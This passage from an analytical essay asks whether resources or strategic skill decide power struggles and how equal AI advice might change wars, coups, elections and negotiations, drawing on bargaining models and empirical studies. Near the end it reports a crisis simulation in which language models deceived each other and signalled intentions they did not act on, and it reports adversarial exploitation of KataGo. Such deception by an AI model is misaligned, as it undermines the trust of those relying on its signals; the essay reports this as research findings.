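Yet both sides would gain from a deal that gave the incumbent 0.9 in each period. The incumbent would get 1.8 instead of 1.7, and the challenger 0.2 instead of the 0.1 it can expect from a war now. But in the second period the challenger could get 0.7 by fighting, so it wouldn't settle for 0.1, and the incumbent knows this. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, makes the same point about states. Both would prefer a guarantee of restraint to war, but they know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

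The size of the fall decides whether peace is possible:

| Incumbent's chance of winning later | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Powell's general condition gives the same answer. War follows if the amount the growing side can secure by force rises, from one period to the next, by more than peace would save. In the bottom row, the amount the challenger can secure by force rises from 0.1 to 0.7, while peace in both periods would save only 0.2. As Fearon stresses, the incumbent in this case fears the peace terms it would have to accept, not a later attack.

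The challenger would probably lose a war now, so it has an interest in solving the problem. It could give up enough of its future strength, for example by handing over weapons, that the incumbent would have at least a 0.6 chance of winning later. Popular support is harder to hand over.

A temporary lead in AI creates the same danger. Suppose a faction's resources would give it a 0.3 chance of winning on equal terms, but it alone has an excellent adviser, which raises the chance to 0.8. Its rivals will have the same adviser in the second period. Fighting now is worth 1.5 to the faction, while waiting is worth at most 1.4. Excellent advisers might therefore lead to peaceful settlements once every side has one, but cause fights while only some do. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two main causes of war to international rivalry. It argues that the risk of pre-emptive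 war is significant and that commitment problems are the larger source of it.

Sometimes a concession itself changes each side's odds of winning. A government that hands over a strategic mountain pass will be weaker in the next round of talks and may have to concede more. In a model Powell draws on, this leads to a long series of concessions but no war, as long as each one shifts the balance of power only slightly. Fighting breaks out when a single concession would shift it a lot. In domestic politics, command of the army may be such a concession, so a government might give up ten lesser ministries peacefully but fight over the army.

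Keeping the peace can also cost more than fighting. Suppose the sides could split the prize 0.7 to 0.3 in each of two periods, but each would have to spend 0.15 per period guarding against the other. The stronger side would end with 1.1 and the weaker with 0.3. Fighting once would bring them 1.3 and 0.5, because the winner would no longer need guards. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. The sides could save the money by promising to disarm, but neither could rely on the other's promise.

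### Sharing power among rulers

Dictators face commitment problems with their own allies, since no court above them can enforce a deal. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), studied authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by unconstitutional means. For 303 of them, he could establish how it happened:

| How the leader lost power | Number |
|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 |
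| Popular uprising | 32 |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 |
| Assassination | 20 |
| Foreign intervention | 16 |

Most of the people who removed dictators already shared in the advantages of office. The figures are good evidence that office strengthens a leader's colleagues as well as the leader, although public anger may also have encouraged some of these insiders. The figures exclude leaders who died naturally or left by the regime's own rules, so they don't measure a typical dictator's risk of a coup.

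Svolik explains why these partnerships break down. A dictator can use his position to take power from his allies a little at a time, and they can deter him only by threatening to remove him. Because a coup might fail, they may let a small power grab pass. Each successful grab makes the next coup harder, and a few dictators, such as Stalin, become so strong that their allies can no longer threaten them. Svolik expects this to be rare, but when it happens, the incumbent has used his office to become stronger, as step 4 predicts.

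Allies may also strike because waiting risks letting the other strike first. Suppose two generals share power equally and each would win an open fight with chance 0.5. A surprise attack raises the attacker's chance to 0.7. If fighting loses the attacker 0.1, striking first is worth 0.6, so each general needs a share of at least 0.6 to leave the other alone. Their shares would have to total 1.2, but there is only 1 to divide. Both would prefer peace to an open fight, but neither can safely promise not to strike.

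Rulers can reduce this danger by expelling their allies, but the expelled allies may rebel. Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, used data on which groups held power in sub-Saharan Africa and who led coups and rebellions there. He found that ethnic exclusion replaced the risk of a coup with the risk of civil war. Rulers were especially likely to expel the people who had helped them seize power. In the three years after such a purge, these former allies and members of their ethnic groups were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they had been at the top of the regime. Some of that difference may arise because rulers purge the allies they already have reason to fear.

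A ruler might purge an ally even if this makes violence more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ally in the cabinet has a 30% chance of attempting a coup and would succeed half the time, so the ruler has a 15% risk of losing power. If purged, the ally would have a 60% chance of rebelling but would succeed only one time in ten, so the risk falls to 6%. The purge makes the ruler safer but doubles the chance of violence, and the country bears the harm of any war.

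Rulers' own interests can also prevent settlements with outsiders. In another of Powell's models, victory improves the ruling group's chance of staying in power at home. Suppose a country would win a war with chance 0.7, and war destroys 20% of the prize. If the country acted as a single actor, it should accept any share of the prize above 0.56, and its enemy would concede up to 0.76. But suppose whichever group governs takes 80% of the country's share and the other group gets the rest, and the present rulers would keep power with chance 0.5 after a settlement and 0.9 after a victory. They would then refuse anything below about 0.83, which is more than the enemy would concede, so no settlement is possible.

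Some rulers share power for long periods. Meng and colleagues argue that besides money and jobs, which a ruler can take back, the other side needs a way to punish the ruler for breaking promises. Strong courts or parties can provide one, but only if the ruler can't easily ignore them. In 2019, for example, Sudan's military promised elections within 39 months, but it still ruled in 2022.

Where institutions are weak, rivals can instead keep some force of their own, such as control of the defence ministry or a rebel army's weapons. That protects their share but also equips them for a coup. Roessler and Ohls, in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States*, trace inclusive governments to a balance in which the ruling group and its rival can each seriously threaten the other. A weak group has little to bargain with, however fair its claim, so here too the strong gain a place in government.

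### What better advice would change

Better advice would help most with misjudgement. Two general staffs can study the same facts and disagree about who would win because the problem is too hard for them. Fearon doesn't count this as a reason for fully rational states to fight, since perfect reasoners with the same information would reach the same estimate. Factions with near-optimal advisers and the same information would come close to agreeing. They should also be better at finding ways to divide a prize that is hard to split, for example by offering a defeated candidate control of a region and its revenue.

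Advisers can't make their clients reveal secrets, and good advisers will often recommend keeping them. In principle, both sides could show their plans to a neutral AI system that published only the odds. But each side would have an incentive to submit false plans, so the system would need a way to check them.

Rivals may fight even when they know each other's strength and aims. Powell notes that after a few years of civil war, the fighters usually know each other's strength and determination well, yet some of these wars last many more years. In the 1930s, Britain made concessions partly because it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. It became more willing to fight as it learned more and concluded that he wanted more than it would ever concede.

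Advice can't make a promise binding either, but it can help the sides find a deal that both will still want to keep later. A good adviser might suggest that the challenger disarm in stages, or that each side keep enough force to defend its share but too little for a surprise attack. Whether such a deal exists depends on the weapons, the institutions and how fast the balance is shifting. Good forecasts could even cause a fight. An incumbent that expects to keep its 0.9 chance of winning has no reason to attack a small opposition party, but it may have one if an adviser shows that the chance will fall to 0.2.

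## Evidence from contests between skilled sides

A direct test of the four-step argument would compare struggles in which both sides plan very well with struggles in which the quality of their planning differs widely. If the argument is right, the same lead in resources should win more often in the first group. The difference may be small. In the earlier model, with noise at 1, the stronger side wins 84% of struggles when skill is equal and 76% when it isn't. A researcher would need about 200 struggles of each kind for a gap of that size to be twice its standard error.

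The researcher would also have to measure skill without looking at who won, which is hard because people tend to call a general brilliant after a victory. Nobody has such a dataset for struggles over governments, so the available evidence is indirect. Wars offer the longest record of contests in which one side had more resources. American presidential elections put two professional campaigns against each other every four years. With AI agents, researchers can make the players identical.

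### How well material strength predicts who wins

Most studies of war measure a country's strength with the Composite Indicator of National Capability. The textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* explains that this index combines a country's shares of six world totals: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, population and urban population. The capability ratio is one side's score divided by the sum of both sides' scores, so a ratio of 0.5 means equal strength.

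Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars. They also used machine learning to build a new score from the same data, and it predicted outcomes about ten times as well. The ratio's poor performance is therefore not strong evidence against the claim that resources decide, because the figures on soldiers, steel and population contained much more information about who would win than the ratio captured.

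An invented example shows how the ratio can lose information:

| Share of world total | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending | 2% | 9% |
| Military personnel | 10% | 2% |
| Iron and steel | 1% | 7% |
| Energy consumption | 1% | 7% |
| Population | 10% | 2% |
| Urban population | 6% | 3% |
| Average | 5% | 5% |

The ratio is 0.5, which suggests an even fight, although A has a large, poorly equipped army and B has a small, modern one. A method that weights the six figures differently, and lets those weights depend on each other, could distinguish the two countries.

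A tenfold improvement may still leave a lot unexplained if the starting point was close to zero. For example, if the ratio removed 2% of the error in a forecast, a score ten times as good would remove 20% and leave 80%. The remaining error could come from chance, skill or resources that the six figures miss, such as legitimacy and position. The result favours the view that resources matter on average, but it doesn't separate contests between equally skilled sides from the rest, which is its main weakness here.

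The political scientist Michael Beckley has argued that a better measure of resources would explain much of what looks like skill. Most studies of international relations treat military power as a direct product of material resources, but Beckley (2010) describes a growing body of research which holds that non-material factors, such as democracy and Western culture, affect how well states turn resources into fighting power. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), Beckley found that these factors no longer explained differences in military power once he compared countries with the same GDP per person. Richer countries have better technology, infrastructure and education, which is partly why their armies fight better.

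In a 2018 article, *The Power of Nations*, Beckley proposed measuring power by multiplying a country's GDP by its GDP per person. The measure is meant to account for what a large population consumes before anything is left for an army. Suppose one country has a GDP of 1,000 and 100 people, and another has a GDP of 600 and 12 people. The first scores 1,000 × 10 = 10,000, and the second, despite its smaller economy, scores 600 × 50 = 30,000. The measure fits the First Opium War, in which Britain defeated China even though China had many more people and a larger economy.

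Beckley's findings support the idea that resources win wars, but they pose a problem for the four-step argument. If wealth produces competence, richer sides have usually had better planners as well. Giving both sides equally good advice would remove that second advantage, as in the earlier example of the government with 7 units of resources and advisers twice as good as the movement's. The main weakness of this evidence is that it concerns states and relies on GDP per person, which reflects many things at once. An AI adviser could replace a staff college, but not the roads and mechanics that keep an army moving.

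Higher military spending alone seems to raise the chance of winning only slightly. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), a working paper that had not been peer-reviewed, combined data on armed conflicts and military spending in 161 countries over 75 years. It found that 12% more military spending was associated with a 0.52% higher probability of winning. If that relationship held for larger increases, doubling a budget, which takes about six increases of 12%, would be associated with a probability only about 3% higher.

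Most of these conflicts were within states, so they are closer to struggles over a government than the interstate wars in other studies are. But Benmelech and Monteiro could identify a clear victor in only about 30% of them. Governments may also spend more when they expect a hard fight, which would make spending look less useful than it is. The small effect is therefore weak evidence against the resource argument. Spending was more clearly connected with casualties. The same 12% increase was associated with 3.4% fewer deaths on the spender's own side, even though total battle deaths per year were 1.8% higher.

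Records of wars may also understate the effect of strength, because a side that expects to lose has reason to settle. Suppose that in 100 lopsided disputes, the weaker side gives way 90 times and fights 10 times. It fights only when it has a hidden advantage, so the stronger side wins 6 of the 10 wars. A historian who studied only the wars would conclude that strength helps a little, even though the stronger side got its way in 96 of the 100 disputes.

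### What happens when both armies fight well

The military scholar Stephen Biddle came closest to comparing resources at different levels of skill. In *Military Power* (2004), he argued that how armies use their forces has mattered more than numbers or technology since the First World War. By 1918, artillery and machine guns could destroy any large, visible body of troops. Armies survived by adopting what Biddle called the modern system. Attackers move from cover to cover in small, dispersed groups while other units fire at the defenders to keep them from shooting back. Defenders hide, spread their positions over a deep area and keep reserves for a counterattack.

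Two of his cases show how this can outweigh numbers. In March 1918, German troops trained in these methods attacked a British army that had put too many men near the front line. The Germans had only a modest advantage in numbers, but they broke through after years in which such attacks had gained almost nothing. In July 1944, during Operation Goodwood in Normandy, the British attacked with far more tanks than the Germans had and with enormous support from bombers. Their tanks advanced in dense, exposed formations against a deep defence, and the British lost hundreds of them without breaking through.

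In Biddle's account, numbers and weapons count for less when one side uses the modern system much better than the other. When both have mastered it, neither can rely on the other's mistakes, and the material balance affects more strongly how much ground an attack gains. The four-step argument predicts this pattern, which also fits the chess games in which a program gave up a piece and won through its opponent's errors.

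Biddle's detailed cases are few and come from large conventional battles, so they are weak evidence about coups or insurgencies. They also suggest that advice alone can't make every side equally skilled. The modern system depends on junior officers who can act without orders and soldiers who have practised for months. An adviser could explain it to a president in an afternoon, but the president's army still couldn't carry it out. A government that fears a coup may not want independent junior officers anyway. Because a faction's troops must already have this skill when a struggle starts, it resembles a resource more than a plan.

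### How the weak win unequal wars

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied wars in which one side was much stronger. He measured strength by multiplying a side's armed forces by its population. He halved the stronger side's figure, since strong states usually have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. Between 1800 and 1998 the weaker side won nearly 30% of these wars, and it won more often as time went on.

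He explained this by how the two sides' strategies combined. A direct strategy aims to destroy the other side's ability to fight, as when two armies meet in battle, while an indirect strategy aims to destroy its will to fight. An indirect strategy usually means guerrilla warfare for the weaker side and what he called barbarism for the stronger side. Barbarism includes the systematic targeting of civilians and bombing campaigns that accept civilian deaths despite serious doubt that they are working. He expected the stronger side to win when both sides chose the same approach, because nothing would then deflect its power. When the approaches differed, he expected the war to drag on until the stronger side's public or elite gave up.

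A reading note from the French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces the results from his later book, which covers wars up to 2003:

| | Stronger side won | Weaker side won | Number of wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same approach | 76.8% | 23.2% | 151 |
| Opposite approaches | 36.4% | 63.6% | 22 |

The second row covers only 22 wars, of which the weaker side won 14, so its underlying success rate in such wars could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 80%. The weaker side also won about 35 of the 151 same-approach wars. So about seven in ten of its victories came in wars that, according to the theory, it should have lost. Either the weaker sides were lucky in those wars, or they had advantages that population and army size don't capture.

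Arreguín-Toft wrote that "every strategy has an ideal counterstrategy". This makes the choice of approach a game in which the stronger side wants to match the weaker and the weaker wants to avoid a match. We can use his percentages as the stronger side's chances of winning and assume that both sides choose freely, at the same time. The best plan for each is then to pick an approach at random, with equal odds. Half of all wars would involve opposite approaches, and the stronger side would win

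(76.8% + 36.4%) ÷ 2 = 56.6%

Opposite approaches account for only 13% of the wars in the record, and the stronger side won 72% of all the wars. If the percentages held, near-optimal play by both sides would therefore have lowered the strong side's win rate by about 15 percentage points. Weak sides seem to have fought on the strong side's terms much too often, and good advisers would tell them to stop. According to the four-step argument, equal advice should have the opposite effect.

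However, assuming that both sides choose freely and simultaneously favors the weaker side. Guerrillas need a sanctuary, such as mountains or a friendly border, and a population that will feed and hide them. According to the table, the stronger side has a 77% chance of winning if it can see its opponent's approach and then match it, but a 36% chance if the weaker side can adapt last.

Neither side can quickly change how it fights. Arreguín-Toft pointed out that forces, equipment and training built for one kind of war don't suit another, and that military organisations resist the change. The United States and the Soviet Union both prepared for tank battles in Europe because each saw the other as the main threat, but the Americans later fought guerrillas in Vietnam and the Soviets fought them in Afghanistan. Even if an adviser had warned them, retraining their armies would have taken years.

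The strong side's matching strategy against guerrillas also has drawbacks. In the Caucasus, Russia defeated the Murids, who fought from forests and mountain forts, by cutting down much of Chechnya's forest until its heavy artillery could get within range. Attacks on civilians can cause opposition at home and bring in foreign powers. A government that uses them against its own citizens also damages its legitimacy, which it may need more than the territory.

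Some of the coding favours the theory. When strategies changed during a war, Arreguín-Toft classified the war by its final phase. The South African War of 1899 to 1902 began with conventional battles and ended with Boer guerrillas facing a British campaign against civilians, so he counted it as a same-approach war, which the stronger side won. But a side may have chosen its final strategy because of how the war was going. The definition of barbarism has a similar problem. It includes bombing campaigns that continued after evidence of failure, which excludes campaigns that succeeded quickly. This favours the theory's prediction that such bombing will fail against a conventional defence.

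Andrew Mack offered a rival explanation in 1975, arguing that the stronger country loses because its survival is not at stake, so it cares less about the result and its public or elite tires first. Arreguín-Toft answered that strong states often behave as if their survival were at stake, and that Mack's theory can't explain why the weak win more often than they used to. Both explanations depend on the strong side being able to go home. A government under attack in its own capital can't, so it may fight much longer than an empire would in a distant colony.

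The record of unequal wars supports the second reply, that a side can win by changing the kind of contest it is in, more than it supports the other two views. But guerrilla warfare has long been a familiar move. If both sides know the list of approaches, choosing among them is a game with fixed moves, and an adviser can find the best mix. The 22 cases also include armies whose leaders chose badly, so the cases don't show how often the weaker side would win against a well-advised opponent.

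### Why election results follow the fundamentals

The two sides in a United States presidential campaign are closer to equal in skill than those in most wars, because both parties can hire experienced strategists, run polls and spend enormous sums. Andrew Gelman and Gary King studied these campaigns in *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls So Variable When Votes Are So Predictable?* (1993). In the summer of 1988, Michael Dukakis led George H. W. Bush by as much as 17 points in the polls, but he lost the election by almost 8. Before the campaign, political scientists could forecast such results fairly well from "fundamentals" such as economic growth and how each state usually votes.

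Gelman and King argued that in the summer, voters don't yet know enough to act on their interests and values. They learn from the campaign which candidate fits these better, and by November most choose the candidate the fundamentals implied. This happens only if both campaigns are competent and well funded. Gelman and King would expect a party that stopped campaigning to do worse than the forecast.

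A simple equation shows the reasoning:

A's vote share = fundamentals + b × (A's campaign − B's campaign) + noise

The number b is how many percentage points a side gains from each unit of campaigning. Suppose the fundamentals give A 52%, each side puts in 10 units of campaigning, and b is 0.5. The two campaigns cancel out, so A can expect 52%. If B stopped campaigning, A could expect 57%. But if b were zero, A could expect 52% whether or not B campaigned. So when the campaigns are equal, the expected result is the same whether campaigning works well or not at all.

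If the effects of rival campaigns cancel out, a party with an excellent AI strategist would gain a lot, but only until its rival had one too. If campaigning hardly works, exclusive advice would gain a party little, and sharing the advice would change little. In both cases, fundamentals would decide the election once the parties had equal advice, but only in the first would equal advice have shifted power towards the side that fundamentals favour.

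Gelman and King used primaries, in which a party's members choose its candidate, to support the idea that campaign effects cancel when the campaigns are evenly matched. Primary candidates often differ greatly in money and fame, and many voters don't know them at first. Polls swing widely and forecasts are poor, as we would expect if unequal campaigns have large effects. But primaries also lack the strongest fundamental, because voters can't use the party label to choose between candidates from the same party. Their unpredictability might therefore have little to do with how unequal the campaigns are.

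Field experiments can separate the two explanations better because researchers can randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts. The contacted group then receives more from one side while the other side's efforts stay the same, so nothing cancels the extra contact. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 such experiments, nine of which they ran themselves. Their best estimate was that contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections.

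The researchers found exceptions. Campaign contact with voters long before election day had some effect when they measured it immediately, but the effect faded. Contact also worked when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign put effort into finding the voters who would care. Persuasion was more common in primaries and in votes on single issues, where people have no party label to guide them.

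This favours the rival explanation, that general-election campaigning persuades almost nobody. But such an experiment measures the effect of a little more campaigning on people who have already seen a lot of it. A tenth advertisement may do nothing because the first nine have already had all the effect that advertisements can have. The experiment can't show what would happen if one side stopped campaigning for a year, which is the case that matters for Gelman and King.

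Later studies found small effects more often than none. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 randomised experiments with advertisements, mostly about the 2016 presidential race. On average, the advertisements moved vote choice by less than one percentage point, and the effect varied little by sponsor, message or audience. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) compared places that received different amounts of television advertising and found larger effects in races for lower offices than for president. Broockman and Kalla themselves found that in the 2020 election, information about Joe Biden changed more minds than information about Donald Trump. Voters knew less about Biden, so they had more to learn about him.

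Effects this small are barely visible in averages but can decide a single election. In 2016 Trump carried Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one percentage point each, and would have lost the presidency without them. Estimates of persuasion also leave out the votes campaigns gain by getting their own supporters to turn out.

Elections support the claim that something other than campaign skill decides between competent rivals, but it is less clear that resources do. Economic growth and party loyalty are not resources like armed force, money or position, though party loyalty comes close to legitimacy. Clinton's campaign had much more money than Trump's in 2016, and she lost. The fundamentals don't always help incumbents either, because incumbents suffer when the economy does badly, and many forecasting models predict a lower vote share for a party that has held the White House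 for two terms. The main weakness of the evidence is that it comes from a small number of presidential elections in one country, under rules that both sides mostly followed, so it shows little about a movement with a tenth of the government's resources.

### Diplomacy between equal machines

Board games allow a cleaner comparison, because copies of one program have the same skill. *Diplomacy* resembles politics more than chess does. Seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, but their promises aren't binding. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. The board has 34 supply centres, each of which lets its owner keep one army or fleet, and a player needs 18 to win outright. There are no dice, and all units are equally strong, so taking a defended place requires support from another unit, often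 an ally's.

The countries start with almost equal forces, four units for Russia and three for everyone else, but their positions differ. Players generally consider Austria exposed because it sits between Italy, Russia and Turkey. England and Turkey are in corners and easier to defend. If seven copies of a program played each other many times and position made no difference, each country would win about one-seventh, or 14%, of the games that someone won outright. Any lasting difference between the countries would come from the starting position, not skill.

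Researchers studying *Diplomacy* have mostly compared programs, so they average results over the countries instead of comparing one country with another. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an online league against people who did not know they were playing a machine. It scored more than twice the average of the human players and finished in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. Cicero negotiated and planned well enough to beat most people, but its opponents were weaker, so the result is evidence about contests between players of unequal skill.

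Cicero needed special training on records of human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, by Alexander Duffy and colleagues (2025), describes software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including negotiations, without such training. Larger models did best, though smaller ones could also play adequately. If the models in a game differ in strength, a win for France may show only that the best model was playing France.

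If one country really won 20% of decisive games instead of 14%, a fair test would need about 150 such games before the gap was twice its random error. Copies of one model might also share habits, such as trusting a neighbour too long, and a country that profits from that habit would look stronger than it is. So results from *Diplomacy* don't yet support any of the three views over the others, though the game offers the best available way to test them. It could show whether position decides the winner, whether the other players ally against the leader, and how often repeated games with identical players in identical positions produce different winners.

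Even a clear result would apply only to a game with a fixed map and a short list of legal orders. Players can be more inventive in negotiations, but they cannot found a new country or persuade an army to desert.

### Crisis simulations and persuasion

Crisis simulations give AI agents a less restricted problem. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models tried to deceive each other, signalled intentions they did not act on, and reasoned about what the other side believed. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, and at most they reduced the level of violence.

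The models' deception and reasoning about beliefs show strategic ability, but their refusal to give way suggests that they were not playing near-optimally, since a losing side often does best to settle early. They may have treated the crisis as a story in which leaders stand firm, or they may have put little weight on imaginary deaths. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether resources decide contests between excellent planners. It does suggest that rivals with equally good advice might miss settlements that would suit both. Its main weakness is that nobody can compare the models' choices with those of a real government with the same weapons and information.

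Evidence about persuasion is stronger because the AI tries to persuade real people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Weak movements have often relied on persuasion because a gifted speaker costs little, but they lose that advantage if every side can use a better speaker than any human.

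These comparisons set AI against people, so they show what a side might gain while its rivals still rely on humans. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested more evenly matched persuaders in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*. Before the 2024 American election, they had people talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters about four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters towards Trump, but by less. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced larger effects.

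If both parties reached the same number of voters with such chatbots, most of the effect would cancel, as Gelman and King would expect. The small remainder would go to the side with the more persuasive case, and a party with more money might reach more people. However, the participants had agreed to take part in a study, while a voter at home can close the window. A party may therefore find it harder to get people to listen than to find the right argument. The experiments also measured opinions about candidates soon after the conversation, when persuasion is strongest.

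AI systems have roughly caught up with the best humans at persuasion, negotiation and forecasting, which are all parts of political strategy. Doing each of them better than people still falls short of near-optimal play. Go shows how large the gap between superhuman and near-optimal play can be. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat it. People could also learn its method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

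KataGo had played millions of games against itself, under rules that never change, and still had a serious weakness. An AI political adviser would have far fewer struggles to learn from, and its opponents could also search for its weaknesses. Mistakes might therefore still decide struggles between two factions with superhuman advisers, and a small group with little money could be the first to find some of them.
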